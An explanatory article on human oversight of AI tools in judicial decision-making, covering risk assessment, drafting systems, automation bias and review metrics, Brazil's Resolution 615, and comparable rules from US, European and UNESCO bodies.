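# Human oversight of AI in judicial decision-making

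## What AI does in courts and what human oversight means

Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that judges and their staff used to do themselves. The software ranges from simple tools that estimate whether a defendant will appear for trial to language models that draft rulings. Human oversight means everything people do to check, correct, limit or stop such a system, in individual cases and throughout its life. Nearly every rule on judicial AI requires this oversight, but how much it can achieve depends a good deal on the system's task.

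The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public inventory of digital tools in the justice sector. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counted 176 tools, most of them European. Most of the older entries are ordinary digitisation tools. The 51 that CEPEJ added in 2025 are mostly AI tools, and 33 of the 51 support decisions, for instance by summarising files or calculating compensation. CEPEJ also found that no country has a systematic way of measuring how its tools affect the quality of justice.

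### Five uses

Risk assessment is the use of AI in courts with the longest research record. A risk assessment tool uses statistics to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Kentucky has had one since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version in force from March 2011 to July 2013, which assigned points based on the answers to twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge saw only the category.

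Most tools of this kind are about that simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk assessment, notes that machine learning is rare among the tools courts use. The tools are also only moderately accurate. For six American pretrial tools, including the widely used Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, the review cites an area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. This means that when a tool compares a defendant who went on to miss court or face arrest with one who did not, it ranks the first as riskier roughly 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The people who review these outputs are therefore working with a tool that is often wrong.

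Brazil offers the clearest examples of sorting and grouping. Its Supreme Court takes certain appeals only if they raise an issue of "general repercussion", roughly one that matters beyond the parties. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes the court's VICTOR system, which was trained on 28 such issues. VICTOR flags incoming cases that seem to involve one of them and returns "inconclusive" when it cannot classify a case. A civil servant makes the final decision either way. A second system, Athos, groups appeals that depend on the same legal question so that the Superior Court of Justice can settle them with one precedent.

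For legal research, judges in China can upload a complaint or hearing record to the Same Type Case Reference system and get back comparable past cases. India is also piloting a research assistant for judges, along with a separate tool that takes dictation of orders and judgments, according to the news report *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). Shanghai has gone further with transcription, using a system known as 206 to transcribe whole hearings and label each speaker as judge, prosecutor or defendant. The courts service of England and Wales, HMCTS (2026), lists transcription among the uses it is exploring. Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants* covers plans to test AI in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, to analyse case material and identify cases ready for trial.

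Drafting is the newest use and depends on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content. The Brazilian Supreme Court's MARIA drafts summaries and headnotes for opinions, which the justices then edit and validate. In Rio de Janeiro's state court, ASSIS drafts the decisions themselves from the case file and existing case law. Unlike a points score, generative systems can hallucinate, meaning they present invented content as fact, such as a precedent that no court ever issued.

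### A scale of automation

These uses differ in how much of the task the machine does before a person acts. McKay reproduces the economist Alex Albright's four-step scale for decisions like bail: no algorithm, a prediction, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule that dictates the outcome. A slightly longer scale fits courts better because they do more than set bail.

At the lowest level of involvement, AI supplies information, such as a transcript, a list of similar cases or a label that reads "moderate risk". At the next level, it uses the information to recommend an action, such as releasing a defendant or applying a precedent. At the level above that, it drafts the ruling. The draft contains both a recommendation and the reasons for it, so the judge edits a text instead of writing one.

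At the next level of automation after drafting, the AI's output takes effect unless someone objects. Good court examples are hard to find, but on online platforms, software decides whether a post stays up and qualified staff get involved only afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers. At the highest level, the AI decides alone. The closest court example is Xiao Zhi 3.0 in Hangzhou. According to Ferrari and colleagues, it can decide some e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes, and it took one widely publicised case from start to finish in under thirty minutes. Their evidence on China comes from public documents and secondary literature, and it remains unclear how many decisions there involve AI or whether litigants can refuse it. CEPEJ has received no reports of fully automated decisions made without any human supervision.

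One product can cover several steps of the scale. The Chinese research system retrieves cases, but it can also suggest outcomes, calculate an expected sentence and draft a judgment. A tool's official place on the scale can also differ from its place in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whatever the organisation calls it. This is called "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision, but they frequently followed the score. The EDPS says organisations should treat a system as if it ran on its own when people rely this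 heavily on its recommendations.

### Automation is not impact

This scale leaves out impact, which is how serious a wrong output is for the people concerned and how easily someone can reverse it. A tool higher on the scale is therefore not necessarily more dangerous.

Spain's LexNET, the platform through which lawyers file documents with the courts, shows one side of this. Language software scans each document, extracts names and other details, and fills in the form fields that route the filing to the right place. Users previously had to select these fields one by one. The step is almost wholly automatic, and the usual price of an error is presumably a misdirected document that a clerk can send on. (A missed deadline would be worse, so even here the impact is not zero.)

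Money bail is a sum that a defendant must put up to go free before trial. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set it at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial. Nobody can give those days back, and even a short stay can cause a defendant to lose a job and make a guilty plea more likely. Kentucky's risk tool advises judges on this kind of decision.

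The advice matters even though judges can ignore it. Until June 2011, Kentucky's judges received only a defendant's risk category. The legislature then passed a law recommending no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, without changing the scoring. Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Decisions to release without money bail rose by 50 percent just below the line, where the recommendation applied, and did not change just above it. Albright attributes the increase to judges being able to share the blame with the legislature if they followed the recommendation and a release went wrong. The estimate applies to defendants near the line and gives little information about others, but it shows that a recommendation alone can decide whether some people go to jail. Such effects matter under Brazil's Resolution 615, the national rule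 on AI in its courts, because the level of supervision depends on a tool's effect on rights.

### Two layers of oversight

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This definition covers two different jobs. In case-level review, a person checks a single output before it takes effect in a case, as when a justice corrects MARIA's headnote or a judge reads a risk score and sets bail. In system-level supervision, an institution checks the whole system through testing, logs, audits and incident reports, and can suspend it.

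Review by judges and review by auditors cannot replace each other. A judge can disregard a score that looks wrong for a particular defendant, but cannot see that the tool overrates the risk posed by, for example, young women across the state, because that pattern appears only when hundreds of cases are compared. An auditor can find the pattern, but usually too late to help the people in the sample. The EDPS makes this point about sampling in general, noting that reviewers look at decisions that have already taken effect and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error.

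The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests what each layer needs. For single cases, it lists explicit authority to override, a cap on workload and an easily reached override button. For the system, it lists a record of every override, outside audits, regular samples of the decision logs (10 percent is its example) and "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. Courts might also heed its warning that a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly has a design fault and should not be put into use until the fault is fixed.

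The judiciary of England and Wales covers the two layers in separate documents. It has guidance for individual judges and, since October 2026, a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sets out how the senior judges and officials who adopt AI tools should test, govern and review them.

Three common phrases describe a person's role in overseeing an AI system. With a human *in the loop*, no output takes effect until somebody has acted on it. With a human *on the loop*, the system runs by itself while somebody watches and can intervene. A human *in command* decides whether to use the system at all, for what, and when to withdraw it. Being in the loop is case-level review, and being in command is system-level oversight. Being on the loop can be either, depending on whether the person watches individual outputs or the outputs as a whole. Writers use all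 three phrases loosely. Readers cannot tell from a policy promising "a human in the loop" whether that human has the time or the information to disagree.

### How to tell whether review works

If a court could find out whether each AI output was right, every reviewed case would fall into one of four categories.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Correct result stands | False override |
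| **Machine wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

An *override* is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false override rate* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Good review needs a high catch rate and a low false override rate. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a reviewer who rejects every output catches every error, and one who accepts every output makes no false overrides.

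Courts and agencies more often report a simpler number, the share of all outputs that people override. It mixes the two rates together. If the machine errs in a fraction *e* of cases, the catch rate is *c* and the false override rate is *f*, then

override share = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

and very different reviewers can produce the same result. Take an invented example with 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer overrides 80 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. Another overrides 10 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Both have an override share of 10 percent. The first has a catch rate of 80 percent and leaves 40 wrong results (20 missed, 20 newly made). The second has a catch rate of 10 percent, no better than picking files at random, and leaves 180 wrong results, when the machine with no reviewer would have left 100.

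A low override share is just as ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. This could mean that the tool erred once in twenty cases and the officers caught every error, or that they accepted nearly every recommendation without scrutiny. Incentives make the share even harder to interpret. China's Supreme People's Court introduced a legal language model called FaXin in 2024. Ferrari and colleagues report that it alerts supervisors whenever a judge departs from its recommendation, and that the record is used in the judge's performance review. Judges under such a system may rarely override the model only because they want to protect their careers. A high override share does not prove that judges are vigilant either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often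 override risk tools, and that there is little evidence on when this improves decisions.

The EDPS checklist lists the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as separate measures, but measuring error detection requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is easy for an invented precedent, because anyone can check whether the case exists. It is very hard for bail. A court can see when a released defendant disappears, but it cannot find out whether a detained defendant would have come back. Even a missed court date does not show that a low risk score was wrong, because the score is a probability and some low-risk defendants will miss court. One way around this problem is to plant errors. Airport security does this by projecting fictional threats into X-ray images and recording whether the screener reacts. The EDPS suggests similar exercises for people who supervise automated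 decisions, provided that the tests harm no real person.

### Automation bias and its opposite

The best-known reason for a low catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine misses. A judge who signs a draft that cites a non-existent case makes the first kind of error. A judge who reads only an AI summary, and never learns of an argument it left out, makes the second kind, which is harder to notice because nothing the judge accepted was false. Expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience when the suggestion was wrong.

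Automation bias is checking a tool's output less than the tool's reliability and the stakes warrant. Frequent agreement with the tool is not in itself bias. If a transcription tool gets nearly every word right, a clerk who accepts nearly every word is behaving reasonably.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound outputs because a machine produced them, or because they once saw it fail. Researchers usually call this "algorithm aversion", and it raises the false override rate. The two faults do not cancel out, and the second reviewer in the invented example has both. That reviewer passed 90 of the 100 wrong outputs and changed 90 that were right, but a court that looked only at the 10 percent override share would not notice a problem.

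## Brazil's rule on adjusting supervision to automation and impact

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, set out its rule on judicial AI in *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Article 3(VII) calls for human supervision that is effective, periodic and suited to the AI's lifecycle and degree of risk. Courts may adjust this supervision to the tool's level of automation and its impact.

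The CNJ added the clause on adjusting supervision late in drafting. It had first planned only to amend Resolution 332 of 2020, which it wrote for the case-management software of that time. In the amending draft of September 2024 (CNJ, 2024), the supervision principle did not include the word "periodic" or mention automation and impact. The version that the CNJ's plenary approved in February 2025 included both, and it repealed Resolution 332 instead of amending it. It also added risk classes, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk tools, a chapter on generative AI and a national committee to supervise the scheme. Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for storing, testing and auditing AI models, predates these changes. IDP's *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário brasileiro*, a study from a Brazilian law school, mapped 140 projects from the platform's 2023 listing.

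### What the words of the principle require

Most of the meaning of *effective* comes from Article 32. Judges and court staff must be able to review a system's output and the data behind it in detail, access the system's premises and method, and correct the result, which never binds them. Article 34 adds that court software must require human supervision and let the judge change any AI output "whenever applicable", a qualifier the resolution does not explain. Under Article 19, a judge who uses generative AI must interpret, verify and review the output, and remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it.

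All this gives reviewers the authority to override and, on paper, the information they need, but not the time. The resolution does not cap workload as the EDPS checklist does, although workload is one reason judges turn to AI. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved to a civil court in 2025. Corcioli took the post only because he was willing to explore AI, given the "absurd" volume and repetition of the work. He denies that this is blind delegation and says he has always told his team that they must check everything. The resolution sets no measure, such as a catch rate, to show whether a team under that pressure does so.

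The word "periodic" mostly applies to the system as a whole. Article 11 requires regular audits and continuous monitoring for high-risk tools. Low-risk tools need periodic monitoring and review to confirm that they still belong in that class. The national committee must revisit the high-risk list at least once a year. The resolution doesn't set how often any particular tool must be audited and leaves that to the committee.

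The *lifecycle* runs from the first concept through training, testing and use to retraining and retirement. Courts must check that a tool respects fundamental rights in every phase, including after updates. If they find discriminatory bias, Article 8 requires them to correct, suspend or remove the tool. If they cannot eliminate the bias, they must withdraw the tool and cancel its registration.

The resolution covers automation and impact, the two things to which supervision is supposed to adjust, in less detail. Article 4 defines nineteen terms, but "level of automation" is not among them, and the resolution has no scale running from supplying information to deciding alone. Article 9 directs courts to assess a tool's risk using factors such as the potential impact on fundamental rights, the complexity of the model, its financial sustainability, its intended and potential uses, and the amount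 of sensitive data. Automation is not one of the listed factors.

The resolution addresses impact somewhat more directly than automation. Article 1 makes audits and monitoring proportional to impact. Article 17, which guides the committee when it updates the risk list, names effects on vulnerable groups and harm that is irreversible or hard to reverse. It also mentions tools that trigger significant automatic steps in a case, which is about as close as the resolution comes to treating automation as a risk factor.

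The principle also permits, but does not require, courts to adjust supervision, and the text does not specify in which direction. CNJ's later *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), which its plenary approved in June 2026, states that courts need more governance and human validation as they adopt more automated tools.

### What courts may not use at all

Article 10 first bans some systems regardless of supervision: those that do not allow human review of their results, and those that make users absolutely dependent on a result they cannot change. This rules out the top of the automation scale but not "quasi-automation". A tool that judges follow in every case passes this test as long as they can change its results.

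Under the second ban, courts may not base a decision even partly on tools that assess people's traits, characteristics or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending. This would probably cover a points score like Kentucky's, which counts prior convictions and pending charges, at least where the judge relies on it in the reasons. A tool that predicted only missed court dates might not be covered. Brazil therefore seems to have chosen to prohibit risk assessment tools rather than adjust how they are supervised, so most studies of how judges handle risk scores concern a kind of tool that Brazilian judges should not have.

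Article 10 also forbids predictive profiling of individuals as a basis for labour rulings. It forbids ranking people by their behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. Finally, it forbids biometric systems for recognising emotions.

### High risk and low risk

Everything else is classed as either high risk (*alto risco*) or low risk (*baixo risco*). The annex to the resolution sorts uses by task, with codes that begin with AR for high risk and BR for low risk.

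| Code | Task | What the annex requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| AR1 | Identifying profiles and behaviour patterns of people or groups | Nothing specific |
| AR2 | Judging whether evidence is adequate and what weight it deserves in contested cases | Nothing specific |
| AR3 | Interpreting facts as crimes or other offences | Nothing specific |
| AR4 | Reaching conclusions on how a rule or precedent applies to particular facts, including damages | Nothing specific |
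| AR5 | Facial or biometric identification to monitor behaviour | Nothing specific (Article 37 requires the committee's prior approval) |
| BR1 | Routine procedural acts, sorting, grouping, summaries | A responsible person supervises |
| BR2 | Detecting patterns in decisions and relevant precedents | The tool does not replace human evaluation |
| BR3 | Management reports and statistical analysis for judges | The tool does not replace human evaluation |
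| BR4 | Supporting text for judicial acts | The judge instructs, supervises and finalises |
| BR5 | Polishing earlier human work, or preparing for a high-risk task | Nothing specific |
| BR6 | Statistics for judicial policy | Continuous human supervision |
| BR7 | Transcribing audio and video | A responsible person does the final review |
| BR8 | Anonymising documents | Nothing specific |

In the right-hand column, six of the eight low-risk entries depend on a human check, and none of the high-risk entries mentions one. This is because the check is part of what makes those six uses low risk, so a promise of review lowers the risk class. For high-risk tools, oversight comes from the general articles about review and a set of duties that fall on the court as an institution.

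BR5 also classes a task as low risk if it only prepares for another task that is high risk. A program that selects passages of testimony for a judge to weigh might qualify, even though the judge may never see the passages it leaves out.

### Two tools under the rule

Suppose a state court wants two tools. One drafts rulings, as Rio de Janeiro's ASSIS does, and the other reads the testimony and expert reports in a contested case and rates how much weight each deserves. The court would classify the first under BR4 and the second under AR2.

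The court must register the evidence tool on Sinapses before development starts. It cannot use a commercial chatbot for this purpose, because Articles 19 and 20 bar generative systems that are private or external to the judiciary from high-risk uses. Before the tool goes into production, Article 13 requires plain-language documentation, measures against bias and, where technically possible, balanced training data and automatic logs. The court must also record the degree of human supervision behind the tool's results. Under Article 14, it must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a continuing analysis of how the tool affects fundamental rights. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders should have access to the reports where possible, and the court publishes the conclusions on Sinapses. Regular audits continue for as long as the tool is in use.

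The drafting tool faces much lighter requirements. The court can wait until internal production starts to assess the tool's risk. The resolution allows this delay only for low-risk tools, so the court has to presume the tool is low-risk before assessing it. Before production, the court registers a few basic facts, such as the tool's purpose and whether the court built or bought it. After that, it monitors the tool from time to time. If the court offers no suitable system of its own, a judge may subscribe privately to a commercial model, after training and subject to data protection rules.

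The resolution adjusts system-level supervision, but its requirements for review within a single case are roughly the same for both tools. The judge must be able to change either tool's output and is fully responsible for the decision. A judge who uses the evidence tool does not have to form a view before seeing its rating, or ask a colleague for a second look.

Under BR4, a drafting tool counts as low risk only if the judge supervises the document, produces its final version and has given the instructions for it, especially on preliminary questions and on the merits. A court assigns the risk class once, but the judge has to meet this condition for every draft. If a judge signs drafts unread, the use no longer fits BR4, but the entry on Sinapses stays the same until someone notices.

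BR4 is also hard to distinguish from AR4. Any complete ruling applies the law to particular facts, and a tool that reaches such conclusions is high risk. The natural way to reconcile the two entries is to ask who decided first. A tool that writes up an outcome the judge has already settled provides support, while one that reads the file and proposes an outcome seems to fit AR4 better. Real products are harder to classify. *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (Bonin, 2026) describes Logos, which justices of the Superior Court of Justice can use to prepare both case reports and draft rulings. The state court of Amazonas is developing Arandu Gabinete. According to *Inteligência artificial vai acelerar processos no Tribunal de Justiça do AM* (Gusmão, 2026), it will organise the file and then present a proposed draft to the appeal judge's team, under mandatory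 human supervision. A proposal that arrives before the judge has given any instruction on the merits is hard to reconcile with the wording of BR4.

### Logs, disclosure and incidents

Article 19, paragraph 6 requires the court's internal system to automatically log any use of generative AI to help write a judicial act, for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. The judge decides whether to mention this use in the ruling. The Rio de Janeiro judges' school confirmed this reading in a November 2026 manual. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the manual accepts AI in practically every stage of preparing a decision without express notice to the parties. Only 5.5 percent of judges systematically disclose their use, according to CNJ data reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026).

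Article 33, by contrast, requires some disclosure. Courts must tell outside users clearly when court services involve AI, and must explain that a human authority always makes the final decision. A general notice on a website could satisfy this requirement, but it would not help a litigant find out whether AI drafted their ruling, and the court keeps the log internally.

The log records that a judge used AI, but no article requires it to record what the judge changed. An auditor could therefore count AI-assisted rulings without learning whether anyone had changed the drafts.

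Incident reports fill only part of this gap. Article 42 requires courts to report "adverse events" to the national committee within 72 hours of identifying them, with a description, the causes and the corrective measures. An adverse event is an incident that harms the system's operation, data security or the delivery of services. This definition suits a system failure or a data leak, but it is less clear how it applies to a bad draft. A judge who spots an invented precedent and deletes it has presumably prevented an adverse event, so the reports would not show how many errors reviewers catch. Pedrosa (2026), in *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial*, reported that a court in Santa Catarina published an order in September 2026 that still contained the instructions someone had given to the AI. Whoever finalised the order apparently did not read it closely, but it is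 debatable whether such a slip harms "the delivery of services".

### The exception for auxiliary tools

Article 2(V) lists human participation and supervision at every stage of developing and using AI as a foundation of the resolution. It exempts auxiliary tools that make merely accessory or procedural court services more efficient. This is easy to defend for software that fills in forms, which a judge doesn't need to supervise, but the exemption also covers tools "for decision support".

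The exception for decision support is better read narrowly, as relaxing the requirement to supervise *every stage* of the cycle while keeping the duty to review outputs before they take effect. Read literally, it could cancel the rule, since drafting a ruling is decision support and even the high-risk entries in the annex cover tools that "support the user". That reading is hard to reconcile with Articles 19, 32 and 34, which require review of exactly these outputs. Still, the text does not settle the matter, and a court that wanted to supervise a support tool lightly could cite the exception.

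### The first twenty months

The resolution took effect 120 days after publication, around July 2025. Courts had twelve months from publication, until March 2026, to make existing tools comply. CNJ's *Portaria nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025) named the first members of the committee that was supposed to tell courts how to assess risk. The members did not meet until 30 September, less than six months before the deadline.

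That meeting introduced the committee's five working groups. According to the minutes, CNJ's *Ata n. 2349177* (2025), the group on risk classification and audits would write a protocol for each court to analyse its own systems, rather than validate those systems itself. By 7 November the committee had noticed that few courts were using Sinapses, as recorded in CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025).

On 5 November the committee had written to the courts to ask what AI projects they had. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) gathered the answers on 157 projects in 43 courts:

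| Courts' own answers | Projects |
|---|---|
| Low risk | 108 |
| Risk not yet assessed | 40 |
| High risk | 6 |
| "Medium" risk | 1 |
| Classification unknown | 2 |
| Registered on Sinapses | 51 |
| No intention of registering | 21 |
| Fully compliant with the resolution | 56 |

The single "medium" answer is a minor sign of a problem, because the resolution has no such class. A clearer problem is that courts did not intend to register 21 projects, although Article 24 requires registration of every tool in development or use.

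Courts classified only six projects as high-risk, although the same survey found that 52 projects directly supported judging, with tasks such as drafting, analysing filings and defining the points in dispute, and 56 generated text such as orders and judgments. Nearly all of these may fall on the low-risk side of the line between BR4 and AR4. But the courts classified their own projects, and a high-risk classification would have required audits and an impact assessment. When asked about documentation, courts mentioned an algorithmic impact assessment for only two of 157 projects. Forty-eight projects had no formal performance indicators, and only 13 had public performance reports.

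A companion survey, CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), covered 51 courts as institutions, and IT staff gave most of the answers. Sixteen courts automatically logged the use of generative AI in rulings. Another 18 said the question did not apply to them, so about half of the remaining 33 were doing what Article 19 requires. Twelve courts relied on free or paid personal accounts for their AI licences. Only 26 had an AI committee, and 45 percent had no formal guidance on personal use by judges and staff. All these figures date from November 2025, four months before the deadline, and may have improved since.

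The committee reviewed the results on 5 December. Its minutes, CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), record that most courts had not assessed their compliance or were still adapting. They list 55 projects on Sinapses, while the survey report lists 51. The committee's response was "Sinapses 2.0", a rebuilt platform on which courts would continuously update information about their tools and how they govern them. The project already had a technical team and a budget.

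The adaptation period ended in March 2026. An amendment that month, CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), changed only the seats on the committee and did not extend the deadline. At least one court was apparently still working on the basics two months later. TRT-4's *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026) shows that the regional labour court's AI subcommittee had risk classification, a method for assessing risk and the reporting of adverse events on its agenda for 14 May.

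### Who enforces it

The committee has the formal power to reclassify a tool, order an impact assessment and set a deadline for correcting a fault. Under Article 40, however, its monitoring of breaches is expressly non-disciplinary. If it finds misuse, it can inform whichever body is competent to act.

The committee's internal rules, CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), make some of its powers harder to use. Raising a tool's risk class or ordering an impact assessment that restricts a court's autonomy takes an absolute majority of all voting members. Lowering a tool's risk class appears to need only a simple majority of those present, since it is not on the list of decisions that require an absolute majority. The rules repeat the committee's duty to publish an annual report with the results of audits and assessments. It is unclear whether the committee has issued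 a report or reclassified any tool.

Individual courts can be stricter. In July 2026 the Amazonas court voted to require judges, staff and other collaborators to declare any use of AI that shapes the content of a decision. Júnior (2026), in *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado*, reports that anyone who fails to do so risks a notification, a warning or disciplinary proceedings. They do not have to declare using AI to correct or translate text, produce organisational summaries or draft routine orders. The requirement is thus modestly scaled to AI's impact, and it carries sanctions for individuals, which the national rule does not.

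Brazilian scholars have criticised the national scheme from two sides. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, argue that decisive stages of judging still escape the resolution's control. The annex partly supports this criticism, because summarising a file, finding precedents and preparing material for a high-risk task can all count as low risk, and together they largely determine what a judge reads. Each task, taken alone, does leave the judge free to open the full file, as defenders could reply, but a judge with time to do so would have less need of the tool.

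*A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário* (Brochado and Soares, 2026) discusses impact assessment and the limits of judicial self-regulation. Courts build or buy the tools, classify their risk and carry out the assessments. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote on the national committee. The resolution lets the bar and prosecutors, among others, see impact assessments and petition for an audit when there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights. But they can see an assessment only if a court has classified its tool as high risk or the committee has ordered an assessment. In November 2025 the committee decided not to amend the resolution until it had been in use for longer and suggestions had come in.

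## How other courts limit and supervise AI

Courts outside Brazil also want a person in charge of AI. Some make supervision stricter as the risk rises. Others rule out AI for certain tasks, no matter how carefully a judge would check the result. Many hold the judge responsible and largely let the judge decide how to check AI's work. Most rules combine these approaches, and many are recommendations, whereas Brazil's Resolution 615 is binding.

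### Supervision that rises with risk

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that supports state courts in the US, runs an AI policy consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute. The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) sorted uses of AI into four tiers that February. The group revised them in August, in the TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium's *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025). Neither document binds any court. These are the August tiers:

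| Tier | Examples | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Spellcheck, meeting summaries, first drafts of emails | Supervise the output generally ("on the loop") |
| Moderate | Research on a reliable platform, transcription, routine filings | Verify content such as citations ("in the loop") |
| High | Drafting a substantive opinion, predicting reoffending | Review, revise and make the decision ("in the loop") |
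| Unacceptable | Automating decisions on incarceration, family, health or housing; judging witnesses' credibility | No supervision is enough |

In February the consortium had classed drafting an opinion as moderate risk, alongside legal research. Its main change in August was to move substantive opinions to the high-risk tier because they directly affect precedent and individual rights. The move affected the judge's duties less than the requirements for the tool, since both tiers call for a human in the loop and a judge who signs an opinion makes the final decision anyway. For high-risk work, developers must train the tool on documented legal material that includes local statutes and court practice. As in Brazil, then, the risk class mostly affects system-level supervision.

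The consortium uses phrases like "on the loop" to describe how closely a person checks the output, not whether the output needs that person's approval before it is used. A clerk who requests a first draft of an email is "on the loop", although presumably the email isn't sent until the clerk sends it. The February checklist for users also blurs the distinction between risk tiers. One item is whether they personally review and verify *all* AI content before using it in court work, and a "no" counts as a weakness, even though minimal-risk uses are supposed to need only general supervision.

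The top tier is hard to apply because it includes cases where even an initial AI draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". Almost any draft opinion could have that effect, and the consortium gives no test for separating the drafts it permits from those it rules out. Its rule on risk scores is clearer. A tool may predict reoffending for a judge who then decides on release, but it may not decide on incarceration. Brazilian courts may not base decisions on such predictions at all.

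The consortium recommends scaling supervision because people tend to trust polished, authoritative text too much and because errors do more harm when someone's rights are at stake. It also recommends that courts keep detailed records of the tasks they use AI for. In its checklist, it suggests a first review after 30 days, then quarterly reviews and a comprehensive review each year. Most court rules are less specific about how often reviews should happen.

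CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) control risk mainly by setting the order in which courts introduce tools. Before introducing any tool, a court should audit its readiness, train staff and create an oversight committee. The first phase covers administrative work, such as extracting names and dates from documents. The second adds hearing minutes, routine orders and checks on whether an appeal meets formal requirements. During this phase, courts should run A/B tests, which compare two ways of doing the same work, and look for bias in decisions.

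The third phase introduces more advanced tools, which summarise judgments and appeals and find relevant precedents. In the last step of this phase, tools may propose drafts in highly standardised procedures. Before starting the phase, courts need a positive evaluation of the earlier ones. They also need a separate approval for each step and a plan for going back if it fails. CEPEJ recommends piloting all of this in cases such as payment orders and small claims, where all the evidence is in documents.

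Brazil classes AI-generated summaries as low risk, while CEPEJ holds structured summaries back until the third phase and requires the judge to verify that they match the original. CEPEJ's caution seems better founded because omissions are hard to notice, although checking for them takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

In individual cases, CEPEJ expects judges to understand a tool's limits and thoroughly review every output before using it in a decision. In matters involving fundamental rights, minors, incapacitated people or detention, its guidelines require "full human judicial intervention" and limit AI to technical support. The guidelines are not entirely consistent, because they also set conditions for AI recommendations that affect liberty (a readable explanation and comprehensive human review of every such decision), which suggests that the tool may do more than technical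 support.

CEPEJ also protects judges from pressure to agree with AI. They may opt out of receiving AI suggestions and never have to give specific reasons for departing from one. China's FaXin model does roughly the opposite and alerts supervisors to departures. CEPEJ also says developers should not make their systems as persuasive as possible, since that would encourage automation bias. A court could still count overrides under these rules, but without reasons it would learn less about the tool's errors.

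The stated grounds are the rights to a fair trial and to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the view that developers can reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them. CEPEJ prefers customised tools under public control, but courts have often started with off-the-shelf products. In its October 2025 survey, 46 percent of 33 respondents confirmed that their courts used generative AI, and 74 percent of those mentioned such products, for example ChatGPT or Copilot. CEPEJ also says courts should use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. This may not be feasible yet, and it would exclude most large language models if courts took it literally.

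UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, planned to launch guidelines for courts on 4 December 2025. They contain 15 principles and recommendations for institutions and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes duties from buying and designing a system to evaluating it in use, including "meaningful" human oversight and a clear allocation of responsibility. UNESCO offers the guidelines as a reference for national rules, not as a single model.

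The guidelines also call on judicial authorities to periodically assess how their members use AI, both to find good practices and to detect misuse, according to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary by the law firm Marval. Testing the software cannot reveal such misuse, since a sound tool still does harm if judges use it for the wrong task. UNESCO acted because its survey found that many people in the justice system already used AI and that few had received formal training.

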